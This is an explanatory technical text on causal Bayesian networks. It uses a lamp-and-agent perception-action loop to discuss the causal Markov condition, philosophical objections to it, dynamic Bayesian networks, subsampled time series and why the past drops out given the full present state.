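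One example is a hockey player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and who scores if the goalkeeper is unfit. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2. A coach who cannot tell which players are healthy sees half of all close-range shots go in. If the coach orders a player who is close to the goal to shoot, the probability of scoring is only 1/4, because the player may be injured. For healthy players who know their own condition, the probability of scoring is 1/2 in both cases.

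Schulte and Poupart conclude that an agent learning from its own actions can treat the conditional probabilities it observes as causal effects, because it has access to everything that influenced its choices. The lamp agent meets this condition when it acts, since its reading and memory are the only parents of the action. But it could fail to meet the condition if it later judged its actions from a record that omitted those readings and memories.

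Knowing the order of events can sometimes replace an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem of Judea Pearl's for this case. The method starts with all the earlier variables as possible parents of a variable and removes those that make no difference to its probabilities given the rest. This recovers the true graph if the Markov condition holds, no common causes are missing, the graph has no superfluous arrows, and every combination of values has a probability above zero. The lamp agent violates the last requirement because it presses the button exactly when the sensor reads "off". An observer therefore can't tell whether the button or the reading affects the lamp. Setting the button without regard to the reading would separate their effects.

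### Why the Markov condition should hold

The truncated formula assumes the *causal* Markov condition, which says that a graph of direct causes satisfies the Markov condition. Pearl and Thomas Verma derived it in 1991 from three premises: each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, the noise terms are independent of one another, and the graph is acyclic.

The lamp's rules fit this form. Write 1 for "on" and "press" and 0 for "off" and "leave", and let $\oplus$ stand for addition in which $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. Then

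$$S_t = E_t \oplus U_t, \qquad E_{t+1} = E_t \oplus A_t \oplus V_{t+1}$$

The sensor's noise $U_t$ is 1 with probability 0.2, and a value of 1 makes the reading wrong. The lamp's noise $V_{t+1}$ is 1 with probability 0.1, and a value of 1 makes a press fail or an untouched lamp change. The action and the next memory have no noise.

To derive the Markov condition, take any variable $X$ with parents $Pa$ and noise $U_X$. Because the graph is acyclic, we can write every variable in terms of noise alone by repeatedly replacing parents with their functions. The noise $U_X$ affects only $X$ and its descendants, so the parents and all other non-descendants depend only on other noise terms, which are independent of $U_X$. Once the parents have the values $pa$, the only uncertainty about $X = f(pa, U_X)$ comes from $U_X$, and the other non-descendants carry no information about $U_X$. Therefore $P(x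 \mid pa, n) = P(x \mid pa)$, where $n$ denotes the values of the other non-descendants.

Using functions does not restrict the probabilities, because we can reproduce any table by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and assigning each value of the variable a range as wide as its probability. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, rewrite a perception-action loop this way so that they can replay and alter a simulated agent's history. All their functions take the same random seed as an input, so the noise terms are independent only if each function uses a separate part of the randomness at each step. The derivation depends mainly on this independence.

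Pearl interprets the noise as the combined effect of causes the modeller left out. In this view, large-scale systems are deterministic, and a model satisfies the Markov condition once it includes enough variables to make the omitted causes independent of one another. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines instead treat the condition as an empirical assumption about well-chosen variables. They point out that randomised trials rely on it. Random assignment removes all the causes of treatment that were in the model, so the condition implies that treatment and recovery are independent unless treatment affects recovery. Without the condition, a correlation between treatment and recovery in the trial would not show that the treatment works.

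### Ways to lose independent noise

Hidden common causes are the most familiar problem. Suppose a voltage dip can disturb both the sensor and the lamp, so that the lamp's noise is 1 in half of the cases where the sensor errs and never otherwise. The sensor's error rate is still 0.2, and the lamp's is still 0.1. Now let the lamp start off and someone set the button to "press". After a correct "off" reading, the lamp is certain to come on. After a mistaken "on" reading, it comes on with probability 0.5. The reading therefore still helps predict $E_1$ when $E_0$ and $A_0$, its only parents in the graph, are known.

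The modeller can repair this by adding the voltage, with arrows to $S_0$ and $E_1$. If the voltage can't be measured, a double-headed arrow between $S_0$ and $E_1$ can represent it instead. A variable in such a graph may still depend on its non-descendants given the parents shown, but d-separation still works if paths can include double-headed arrows. A persistent hidden cause, such as an ageing power supply, can link the noise at many time steps.

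Selecting the data can also create dependence between noises that are independent in the world. Suppose the lamp's noise is again independent of the sensor's, but a technician saves only the runs in which the lamp, the sensor, or both went wrong. This keeps 28% of the runs. The lamp malfunctioned in every saved run with a correct reading, but in only 10% of those with a wrong reading. Whether a run was saved is a collider, and everyone who uses the saved runs conditions on it. The causal graph is still right for the full set of runs.

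Variables can also be dependent because of how they are defined. If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are independent quantities, the sums $X + Y$ and $Y + Z$ are generally dependent because they share $Y$, although neither sum causes the other. A modeller who added a variable for "the lamp changed between time 0 and time 1" could not set it separately from $E_0$ and $E_1$. Déletang and colleagues therefore advise choosing logically independent variables if the model is to allow arbitrary interventions.

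A common cause may also fail to screen off its effects from each other because the model describes it too coarsely. Suppose two sensors watch a lamp that is bright half the time it is on and dim the other half. Each sensor always detects a bright lamp and detects a dim one with probability 0.6, with independent errors. Given only that the lamp is on, each sensor reads "on" with probability 0.8, and both do with probability (1 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.68. If one reads "on", the other therefore does too with probability 0.68 / 0.8 = 0.85, since the first reading is evidence that the lamp is bright. Splitting the lamp's "on" state into "bright" and "dim" restores the conditional independence.

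The premise that the network is acyclic is easier to satisfy in a model with time steps, because the steps only have to be short enough that no influence travels from the agent to the environment and back within a single step.

### Causes that produce their effects together

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that some causes produce several effects in a single random event. Her best-known example is a chemical factory that makes a chemical with probability 0.8 and, whenever it does, also makes a pollutant. The factory is the only common cause, and neither product causes the other. If the factory screened off the two products from each other, both would appear with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when it runs, but they actually appear together with probability 0.8.

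The usual reply is that the model should also include whether the reaction succeeded, since that variable screens off the chemical from the pollutant. Cartwright can answer that, by assumption, the factory has no such intermediate step and no finer description that settles the outcome in advance. Her objection therefore requires the process to be random in itself, rather than to look random only because a cause is unknown.

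Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend the condition more generally, arguing that it is implicit in the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Roughly, if we hold a variable's direct causes fixed, whatever still makes it vary acts like an intervention on it. If a second variable still varies with it, changing the first appears to be a way of changing the second, so the first must be a cause of the second. In the factory, however, the remaining variation affects both products at once, so it is not an intervention on the chemical alone. The defence works only if each effect has its own source of variation.

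Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, denies that causes can always be varied separately. In a toaster, a lever moves the rack that holds the bread and also breaks an electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so no separate cause can move the rack while the toaster is intact. Cartwright also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum and is sealed so well that nobody can reach one part without affecting all the others. The parts still seem to cause one another's movements. Cartwright argues that varying one cause separately is a good test for causation, but that causation can exist where the test is impossible.

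The toaster satisfies the Markov condition, because the lever's position completely determines what the rack does. But the truncated formula also gives a result for an intervention that sets the rack independently of the lever, which would require taking the toaster apart. Cartwright sees no reason to assume that some other arrangement must always make such an intervention possible.

Hausman and Woodward accepted that Cartwright had found gaps in their argument and reconstructed it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that violations of the condition would conflict with the widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. In *From metaphysics to method* (2006), Cartwright replied that their proof was invalid and that its premise was about a test for causes, not about whether causes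 can be used to manipulate effects.

The factory example shows that the condition does not follow from the concept of a common cause alone. This matters little for the lamp, because sensor errors and button failures arise in separate devices. A modeller who found a joint random event could merge its effects into one variable, but the model could then no longer represent an intervention on just one of them. Schurz (2017), in *Interactive Causes*, instead revises the theory to allow common causes that don't screen off their effects, with random decay as the main example.

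The most serious candidates for real exceptions come from quantum mechanics. Two particles prepared in a particular joint state always give opposite results when experimenters measure their spins in the same direction, even when the particles are too far apart for one result to influence the other. No local common cause screens off these results from each other. Philosophers still dispute which causal structure, if any, describes this case, and the answer depends partly on the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

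### Two programs and a digit of pi

According to Papineau (2025), causal inference relies on a principle that leads from correlations to causal connections, usually the causal Markov condition. Some correlations seem to arise without a causal connection. Suppose two computers in different cities each display the binary digit of pi at the same distant position. A reasoner who has never calculated this digit gives probability 0.5 to a 1 on each screen. If the reasoner sees a 1 on the first screen, they become certain that the second shows a 1 too. The outputs share one bit of mutual information, although neither computer influences the other. The programmers' choice of position can't explain the correlation, because the reasoner already knows the position.

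Whether the outputs are correlated depends on what probability means. If probabilities are long-run frequencies, the outputs are independent, because repeating the experiment produces the same digit every time and a constant is independent of everything. They would be correlated only if the position varied from run to run, and then the choice of position would be an ordinary common cause. If probabilities are degrees of belief, the outputs are correlated for this reasoner until someone calculates the digit, because the reasoner doesn't know a mathematical fact that bears on both outputs.

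*Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen* adopts this second view of probability. It describes a causal model as a way of factorising uncertainty, in which the mechanisms account for the connections we believe in and the remaining uncertainty should be uncorrelated as far as we know. A graph with no link between the two outputs fails this requirement, because our reasoner's uncertainty about them is correlated. Adding a variable $D$ for the unknown digit, with an arrow to each output, fixes this and gives the same fork as the coin and its two reports.

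Suppose each computer misprints the digit one time in a hundred, independently of the other. If the first screen shows a 1, the second also shows a 1 with probability $0.99^2 + 0.01^2 \approx 0.98$. For someone who already knows $D$, the first screen gives no further information about the second. If a technician sets the first screen to 1 by hand, the second still shows a 1 with probability 0.5.

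$D$ differs from the coin because nobody can set a digit of pi. The truncated formula would produce numbers for $do(D = 1)$, but no physical process corresponds to them. The arrows from $D$ therefore represent how the outputs depend on a mathematical fact, though the network still predicts the effects of interventions on the computers. Arithmetic already determines the value of $D$, so giving $D = 1$ a probability of 0.5 is reasonable only for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

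In a computer simulation of the lamp, a pseudo-random number generator calculates every sensor error and every failed press from one seed. If the generator is good, someone who doesn't know the seed can treat these events as independent noise, but someone who knows it and works out the sequence can predict them all.

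## Repeating one time step: templates, unrolling and time-invariance

A program that simulates the lamp needs only one copy of the lamp's rules, which it applies at every step. Similarly, a dynamic Bayesian network is a Bayesian network that repeats the variables, arrows and probabilities of one time step for as many steps as the modeller wants. Paul Dagum and colleagues at Stanford developed these networks in the early 1990s for forecasting.

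### From a loop to an acyclic graph

Time indices remove the cycle between the agent and the lamp, because each action affects only the next state of the lamp. They also remove the cycle in Kennaway's simulated controller, whose output and controlled quantity influence each other. The output at one moment affects the quantity at that moment, which affects the output at the next moment.

A dynamic Bayesian network has two parts. The *initial network* contains the variables at time 0 with their arrows and probability tables. The *step template* gives the parents and probability table of each variable in a later time slice, where the parents may be in the same slice or the one before. For the lamp, the initial network has the arrows $E_0 \to S_0$, $S_0 \to A_0$ and $M_0 \to A_0$. The step template repeats these three arrows within the new slice and adds four from the old slice, two into the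 new lamp state and two into the new memory.

We *unroll* the network by starting with the initial network and attaching one copy of the template for each further step. In *Indirect Causes in Dynamic Bayesian Networks Revisited*, Motzek and Möller (2017) give a short argument that the unrolled network is acyclic whenever the arrows within each slice form no cycles. We can list the variables slice by slice, with parents before children within each slice. For the lamp, this order is $E_0, M_0, S_0, A_0, E_1, M_1, S_1, A_1$ and so on. Every arrow points to a variable later in the list, so following arrows never leads back to the variable we started from.

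The joint probability is then a product of one factor per variable, as in any Bayesian network. Write $e_{0:T-1}$ for the lamp's states at the $T$ times from 0 to $T-1$, and likewise for the other variables. The joint probability of the loop over $T$ steps is

$$P(e_{0:T-1}, s_{0:T-1}, m_{0:T-1}, a_{0:T-1}) = P(e_0)\,P(m_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_t \mid e_t)\,P(a_t \mid s_t, m_t) \prod_{t=0}^{T-2} P(m_{t+1} \mid s_t, m_t)\,P(e_{t+1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

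The second product stops one step earlier because the last slice has no successor.

### How many numbers the model needs

Later slices reuse the same tables, so the 16 numbers that describe the lamp's first slice and the two variables it leads to are enough for a process of any length. If every slice had its own tables, the first would need 8 numbers and each later slice would need 14.

| Model | Numbers for 10 steps | Numbers for 100 steps |
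|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted joint table | $2^{40} - 1$, about 1.1 trillion | $2^{400} - 1$, about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$ |
| Same arrows, separate tables for each step | 134 | 1,394 |
| Same arrows and same tables | 16 | 16 |

Most of the reduction comes from the missing arrows, which alone cut a trillion numbers to 134. Reusing the tables keeps the count from growing with the number of time steps. It also lets an investigator learn from a single long run, because each step is another trial of the same mechanisms, whereas with separate tables the run would provide only one trial of each.

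### Same arrows, same tables, same marginals

Researchers use words like "time-invariant" and "stationary" for three different properties. A process can have the same arrows at every step, the same conditional probabilities at every step, or the same marginal probabilities at every step. (A marginal probability is the probability of a variable's value when nothing else is known.)

Conditional probabilities can change over time even when the arrows stay the same. Suppose the lamp's sensor wears out, so that its accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.7 over a year. The lamp still affects the reading, so the arrow stays, but the reading's probability table changes. The modeller can often restore a fixed table by adding a variable for the sensor's wear, with an arrow to the reading. The table then gives the accuracy for each level of wear and stays the same as the sensor wears out.

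Nor do fixed arrows and fixed tables guarantee fixed marginals. The lamp's rules never change, but the probability that the lamp is on does:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp is on | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Agent presses | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A process is *stationary* if the joint probabilities of any stretch of it stay the same when the stretch shifts in time, which implies constant marginals. The lamp only approaches stationarity, because its initial network can't represent the long-run probabilities it would have to start with. In the long run, the lamp is on with probability 0.84 when the memory holds "on" and 0.61 when it holds "off", so lamp and memory are dependent. At time 0, no arrow or common cause connects them, so they are independent whatever numbers the modeller chooses.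 A lamp that is stationary from the start would need an arrow between $E_0$ and $M_0$.

Some loops never become stationary. If a lamp starts on, and an agent presses a perfectly reliable button at every step, the lamp is on at even times and off at odd times forever. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* proves that any loop with finitely many states and fixed tables approaches either a stationary process or one that repeats a finite cycle of marginals, as this lamp does. Under the usual rules, the lamp can't settle into such a cycle, because any combination of lamp state and memory can follow any other in a single step.

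The terminology varies between sources and is easy to confuse. *Dynamic Belief Networks*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses "stationary model" to mean one with the same conditional probabilities at every step. The lamp meets this condition from the start. Biehl and colleagues call this property time-homogeneity. The time-invariance that Klyubin and colleagues assume covers the arrows and the controller, but not necessarily the environment's probabilities.

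This difference affects measurements of information in the loop. The sensor is right 80% of the time at every step. Its reading carries 0.28 bits about the lamp at time 0 but only 0.21 bits in the long run, because the lamp is then usually on and its state is less uncertain. Averaging over a long run therefore gives a sound estimate of how the sensor works, but not of how much the agent learned from its first reading.

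### What different versions of the loop assume

The table compares what may influence the agent's action and memory in three published versions of the loop.

| Version | The action depends on | The next memory depends on | Implied independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues | reading and memory | reading and memory | action and next memory, given reading and memory |
| Biehl and colleagues | memory, which already includes the latest reading | memory, reading and last action | action and latest reading, given memory |
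| *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* | one joint draw, based on reading and memory | the same joint draw | none between action and new memory, given the reading and old memory |

The independence in the first row holds for any agent with a fixed rule, such as the lamp agent or the automata that Klyubin and colleagues evolved. Once the reading and memory are known, the action has only one possible value, so it adds no information. The paper adds that the approach also covers controllers that behave randomly, "without any loss of generality". This is correct only if the controller's action and its next memory vary independently, which they don't if a single random event affects both.

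An agent that acts at random has good reason to let one event affect both. Suppose the lamp agent ignores its reading and flips a fair coin to decide whether to press the button. As with a button set from outside, after an "off" reading the lamp is on at time 1 with probability 0.74 if the agent pressed and 0.26 if it didn't. After an "on" reading, these probabilities are swapped. An agent that remembers both its reading and its action has 0.17 bits of information about the lamp's new state. If it remembers only one of them, the probability is 0.50 in every case, so it has no information about the new state.

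In the 2004 network, this agent can't remember what it did, because its next memory depends only on the reading and the old memory, and neither contains information about how the coin landed. Biehl and colleagues' network has an arrow from the action to the next memory, so the agent can remember its action. They call this an "efference-like" update, after the copies of motor commands that nervous systems use internally.

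Their joint probability, with actions numbered by the environment state they help produce, is

$$P(e_0)\,P(s_0 \mid e_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,P(a_t \mid m_t)\,P(e_t \mid e_{t-1}, a_t)\,P(s_t \mid e_t)$$

The printed equation leaves $m_{t-1}$ out of the memory factor, but the paper's list of mechanisms includes it. The first memory $m_1$ is an exception to the template and depends on $s_0$ alone, because the template would require an action from before the process began.

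The action in this network depends on memory alone, so the lamp agent's two-valued memory would be too small. After each reading, the memory would have to distinguish three situations: the reading was "on", the reading was "off" and the agent should press, or the reading was "off" and the agent should not press. With only two values, the agent couldn't both choose the right action now and remember the reading for the next step.

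Time-invariance also requires a variable to have the same possible values at every step. An agent that remembers everything, the kind Biehl and colleagues study, has a record that gets longer, so its possible records differ from step to step. They therefore give the memory variable one value for every possible record of every length. With two possible readings and two possible actions, the memory variable needs 699,050 values for a loop in which the agent acts ten times.

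*Information Thermodynamics of Agents* takes a different approach to random behaviour and uses a single table for the agent, which gives the probability of each combination of action and new memory. The environment likewise has a single table for the reading and its own next state. With $E$ for the environment's hidden state, the joint probability of an endless loop is

$$P(m_0, a_0)\,P(e_0) \prod_{t=0}^{\infty} P(s_t, e_{t+1} \mid a_t, e_t)\,P(a_{t+1}, m_{t+1} \mid s_t, m_t)$$

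The agent acts first here, and each reading may depend on the action just taken.

A joint probability table for two outputs does not translate directly into a graph. The paper's counterexample is a device with two inputs and two outputs that ignores its inputs and produces either two zeros or two ones, each with probability 1/2. If the modeller draws an arrow from every input to every output, the Markov condition implies that the outputs are independent given the inputs, but they always agree, so one output gives a full bit of information about the other. Cartwright's factory, which made a chemical and a pollutant in the same random event, has the same structure.

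The solution is an auxiliary variable $V$ whose value is the pair of outputs. The inputs have arrows to $V$, and $V$ has an arrow to each output, which copies its half of the pair. The graph then implies no false independence, whatever the table contains. The environment needs an auxiliary variable too, for cases like the voltage dip that disturbed both the sensor's reading and the lamp's next state.

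For the agent with the coin, the graph with an arrow from action to memory and the graph with the auxiliary variable $V$ give the same observed probabilities but different results for an intervention. Suppose someone holds the button down after an "off" reading, so the lamp will be on with probability 0.74. If memory depends on the action, the agent remembers a press and can work out that probability. If the action and the memory are both copies of $V$, the intervention changes only the action. Half the time the agent then remembers not pressing the button and would put the probability at 0.26. Which graph is right depends on whether the agent records what happened to the button or what it decided to do.

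### When the time step is too long

The unrolled graph is acyclic only if no influence travels all the way round the loop within one step. Motzek and Möller show what can happen when the step is long enough for influence to complete the loop. In their example, three employees, Claire, Don and Earl, exchange documents, and a document from someone with false information passes that information on with probability 0.8. Only Claire starts with false information. On the first day Claire sends Don a document, and Don sends one to Earl with probability 0.5.

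Since anyone can write to anyone, arrows within a day would form cycles. The usual remedy is to make each person's state depend only on the others' states the day before. But then Earl can't have false information at the end of the first day, because Don had none the day before. If influence can pass from Claire to Don to Earl on the same day, the probability that he does is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. Motzek and Möller therefore allow templates that contain cycles, as long as the documents people send on any one day don't form a cycle.

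Their figure of 0.32 assumes that Don wrote to Earl after hearing from Claire. If Don wrote first, the correct answer is 0. A daily record can't show which happened first, whichever template the modeller uses. Shorter time steps would show the order, but only if someone noted the times.

Data can also be recorded too rarely to show the independences in a correct template. In the lamp's template, the new lamp state and the new memory are independent given the whole previous slice. Suppose an observer records only every second step, and at time 0 the lamp is on and the sensor reads "on". At time 2 the lamp is on with probability 0.88 if the memory holds "on", but 0.65 if it holds "off". The lamp state and memory at time 2 are dependent given the last recorded slice because the unrecorded lamp state $E_1$ influenced both. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*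 (2016) represents such dependences with double-headed arrows between variables in the same recorded slice.

Skipping steps can also make different mechanisms look the same. If nobody ever presses the button, the lamp is in the same state two steps later with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If someone presses it at every step, the probability is also 0.82, since two successful switches cancel out. An observer who sees only the lamp, and only at every second step, can't tell whether the button is pressed at every step or never.

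This is a practical problem in brain imaging, where scans are often slower than the activity they measure. Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming*, point out that skipped steps often leave a set of graphs equally possible, and they build the effect of skipping into their search for the graph. Most methods do not model this effect. *DYNOTEARS* (2020) presents an algorithm for learning dynamic Bayesian networks from data and acknowledges that, like most such models, it assumes measurements are at least as frequent as the process's fluctuations.

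### Independences that switch on and off

Aghamov and colleagues found that a fixed template can imply different independences in different slices. For variables $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ of the template, they unroll the graph to time $t$ and ask whether $Z_t$ d-separates $X_t$ from $Y_t$. As $t$ increases, the pattern of answers can take an extremely long time to repeat.

Their construction uses prime numbers, and the primes 2 and 3 are enough to show how it works. The example starts with three fair coin tosses, $X_0$, $X_1$ and $X_2$, where the subscripts number the coins, not the times. One token records whether $X_0$ and $X_1$ match, and another records whether $X_1$ and $X_2$ match. The first token starts at the home position of a circular track with two positions, and the second at the home position of a circular track with three. The remaining positions hold tokens with unrelated random marks.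 At every step each token moves one place along its track, while $X_0$ and $X_2$ keep their values.

An observer sees only the tokens at the two home positions. The first original token is home at every second step, and the other at every third. Both are home at times 0, 6, 12 and so on. The observer can then tell from the two tokens together whether $X_0$ matches $X_2$, so the two coins are dependent given what the observer sees. At every other time at least one original token is away from home, and the coins are independent.

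In the graph, each original token is a collider with arrows from two coins, and later tokens on the track are its descendants. The path from $X_0$ to $X_2$ runs through both colliders, so it is open only when the observer knows a descendant of each. Longer versions add a coin and a track for each further prime, and the path is open only when all the tokens are home at the same time. With the first ten primes, a slice has 140 variables, and the pattern repeats every 6,469,693,230 steps.

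Aghamov and colleagues describe the period as exponential in the number of variables $|V|$. For this construction, the growth is closer to an exponential of the square root of $|V|$, which is still faster than any polynomial. They also show that the pattern must eventually repeat. The past matters only through which pairs of current variables it connects by a path without colliders. There are finitely many possible sets of such pairs, and each set determines the next, so some set must recur and everything after it must repeat.

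The long periods depend on arrows that exist only at time 0, here the ones from the coins to the tokens. If every arrow in the initial network also appears within each later slice, the pattern is constant after at most $|V|^2$ steps. A collider-free path that connects two current variables through the past crosses each earlier slice at one variable on the way back and another on the way forward. There are at most $|V|^2$ such pairs, so a path that goes back further must use the same pair twice. Replacing the part beyond the more recent crossing with the part beyond the older one shortens the path. Since the initial arrows recur, the shortened path can turn around in a later slice as the original did at time 0.

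The lamp meets this condition, because its three initial arrows appear in every slice. With four variables the bound is 16 steps, but the pattern settles after one step. The lamp and the memory are d-separated at time 0, when nothing connects them, but d-connected from time 1 on, because the earlier lamp state influences both.

These results are useful in computer security, where an engineer may want to verify that a system's public output stays independent of its secrets at every step, given the public input. An algorithm can check such requirements in polynomial time when the initial arrows recur, but the problem is NP-hard for templates in general.

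### When the probabilities are known

An independence that the graph does not imply may still hold at one step by coincidence, because of the particular values in the conditional probability tables. Aghamov and colleagues show that deciding whether this ever happens is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, a long-standing question in number theory.

The Skolem problem concerns sequences in which each term is a fixed weighted sum of the $k$ terms before it:

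$$u_{n+k} = a_{k-1}u_{n+k-1} + \cdots + a_0 u_n$$

The Fibonacci sequence, in which each term is the sum of the previous two, is an example with $k = 2$. The problem is to find an algorithm that decides, for any such sequence, whether some term is zero. Calculating terms one by one will find a zero if there is one, but will never end if there isn't. Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, say the problem has been open for many decades. According to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (September 2026), algorithms exist for sequences with $k$ up to 4, and the problem is open for $k \ge 5$.

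To link the two problems, Aghamov and colleagues convert any such sequence into a dynamic Bayesian network. One variable, $Y$, is a fresh fair coin at every step. If it lands tails, the other variables jump to a uniformly random state. If it lands heads, they follow fixed random rules derived from the sequence. The variable $X$ indicates whether they are in one particular state, and at step $n$

$$P(X = 1 \mid Y = 1) - P(X = 1 \mid Y = 0) = 2^{-n}\,\eta\,\rho^n\,u_n$$

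where $\eta$ and $\rho$ are positive constants. $X$ and $Y$ are therefore independent at step $n$ exactly when $u_n$ is zero. An algorithm that could tell whether $X$ and $Y$ ever become independent would solve the Skolem problem. The networks needn't be large, since five two-valued variables per slice are enough for $k = 5$. Nor does it help if all the initial arrows recur, although that condition made the question about d-separation easy.

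The lamp example is easier. The lamp and the memory are independent at time 1, because $M_1$ is a copy of the first reading, which gives no information about $E_1$. From time 2 on, the lamp is more likely to be on when the memory holds "on" than when it holds "off", and the difference between the two probabilities settles near 0.23 without ever returning to zero. A network is difficult when the dependence fades towards zero without settling on one side of zero, because the dependence could then be exactly zero at any later step.

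It is also unclear how rare such coincidences are. In Meek's proof that almost all tables are faithful, every variable can have its own table, so ten steps of the lamp have 134 free numbers. Networks that reuse their tables have only 16, so they form a set with zero volume in that larger space, and Meek's theorem would hold even if all of them were exceptions. Aghamov and colleagues expect that almost all of them are faithful too, but have not proved it. Meek's argument uses tables that make the variables along one path dependent and isolate all the others, but in a repeated template, a variable on the path may share its table with one that must be isolated.

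## Why the past drops out once the present is known

In a repeated network, the future is independent of the past given the present at every step, because this independence follows from the arrows. In the perception-action loop, for example, everything later is independent of everything earlier given the environment $E_t$ and the agent's memory $M_t$. An independence between two variables in the same slice is less dependable, since it may hold at some steps and fail at others.

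The earlier variables are all those at times 0 to $t-1$. The later ones are the reading $S_t$, the action $A_t$ and everything from time $t+1$ on. In symbols,

$$P(\text{later} \mid e_t, m_t, \text{earlier}) = P(\text{later} \mid e_t, m_t)$$

$E_t$ and $M_t$ together, but neither alone, make up the loop's *full state*, a set of present variables through which all influence of the past on the future passes.

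### Why the lamp's state is not enough

Suppose an observer sees that the lamp is off at time 1 and wants to know whether it will be on at time 2. If the sensor read "off" at time 0, the agent's memory now holds "off". The agent will press the button if it reads "off" again, which has probability 0.8. The lamp is then on at time 2 with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

If the earlier reading was "on", the memory holds "on" and the agent will leave the button alone whatever it reads next. The lamp can then come on only by itself, which happens with probability 0.10.

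The earlier reading therefore matters a great deal to someone who knows only the lamp's present state, because it influences $E_2$ along the path $S_0 \to M_1 \to A_1 \to E_2$, which bypasses $E_1$. If the observer also knows $M_1$, the earlier reading adds nothing, which is unsurprising here because $M_1$ is a copy of it. The lamp's earlier state is a better test, since nothing in the present copies it.

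| Known at time 1 | On at time 2, if the lamp was off at time 0 | On at time 2, if the lamp was on at time 0 |
|---|---|---|
| lamp off | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| lamp off, memory "off" | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| lamp off, memory "on" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first row, a lamp that was on and is now off probably went out because the agent misread it as off and pressed the button. In that case the agent's memory holds "off", so it is likely to press again. An observer who already knows the memory doesn't need to infer it from the lamp's past.

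Textbooks on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, often treat the environment's state as sufficient. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the condition for the next state given the current state *and the action*. The lamp example fits this condition, because if the lamp is off and the agent presses, it comes on with probability 0.9, whatever the agent read before. But predicting the action too requires knowing the agent's memory.

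### Two proofs

The first proof uses d-separation. A line drawn through the unrolled graph just after $E_t$ and $M_t$ separates these two and all earlier variables from the later ones. Only four arrows cross the line, all forwards. They go from $E_t$ to $S_t$ and $E_{t+1}$, and from $M_t$ to $A_t$ and $M_{t+1}$.

Any path from an earlier variable to a later one first crosses the line along an arrow that leaves $E_t$ or $M_t$. The variable that the arrow leaves can't be a collider on that path, and the observer knows its value, so it blocks the path. This holds for every such path, including those that run far into the future before turning back.

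In a plain chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$, as in *Modelling Gene Expression Data using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, knowing $X_2$ blocks the only path between $X_1$ and $X_3$. The loop between agent and environment has many paths from past to future, but each must pass through one of two places.

The second proof splits the joint product. Let $f_k$ stand for the four factors that take the loop from time $k$ to time $k+1$:

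$$f_k = P(s_k \mid e_k)\,P(a_k \mid s_k, m_k)\,P(m_{k+1} \mid s_k, m_k)\,P(e_{k+1} \mid e_k, a_k)$$

For a loop that ends with $E_T$ and $M_T$, the joint probability is

$$\Big[P(e_0)\,P(m_0)\,f_0 \cdots f_{t-1}\Big] \times \Big[f_t \cdots f_{T-1}\Big]$$

The first bracket contains only $e_t$, $m_t$ and earlier variables, and the second contains only $e_t$, $m_t$ and later ones. The second bracket sums to 1 over all values of the later variables, for the same reason that descendants dropped out of the product formula earlier. The first bracket is therefore the probability of the earlier variables together with $e_t$ and $m_t$. Dividing the joint probability by the first bracket leaves the second, which is therefore the probability of the later variables given everything up to the present. Since the second bracket contains no earlier variables, this probability depends only on $e_t$ and $m_t$.

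A program that simulates the lamp can therefore overwrite its old values. Two bits are enough to continue the run with the right probabilities.

### What the proofs assume

Both proofs start from the Markov condition, which requires the noise terms of different variables to be independent. The theorem still holds under some violations of this condition, such as the voltage dip that disturbed both a sensor reading and the lamp's next state. $S_t$ and $E_{t+1}$ both lie on the later side of the line, so if each step has its own dip, independent of all the others, the past is still irrelevant given $E_t$ and $M_t$. The same is true of a random event that affects both the action and the next memory. The theorem can fail because of shared noise only if that noise connects different steps.

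An unmodelled cause that acts at several times creates this connection. Suppose the sensor is equally likely to be sound or broken. A sound sensor is right with probability 0.8, and a broken one with probability 0.5. The second reading will match the lamp with probability 0.68 if the first reading matched, and 0.59 if it didn't. This difference remains even if we know $E_1$ and $M_1$, because we still don't know whether the sensor is broken.

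Biehl and colleagues give their agent an internal model of an environment whose probabilities it doesn't know, and they represent the unknown probabilities as extra variables with arrows to every time step. They therefore include these variables in the conditioning set when they use d-separation to separate the agent's past data from its future. An agent that doesn't know these probabilities can learn from its past, because old data are evidence about mechanisms that still operate.

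A similar repair works when the persistent cause changes over time. In *Remarks on Non-Markov Processes*, van Kampen (1998) discusses "coloured" noise, whose values at different moments are correlated. A quantity driven by such noise depends on its past even given its present value. If the noise depends on the past only through its current value, the quantity and the noise together form a full state. In the simplest case, the noise has two values and switches between them at a constant rate.

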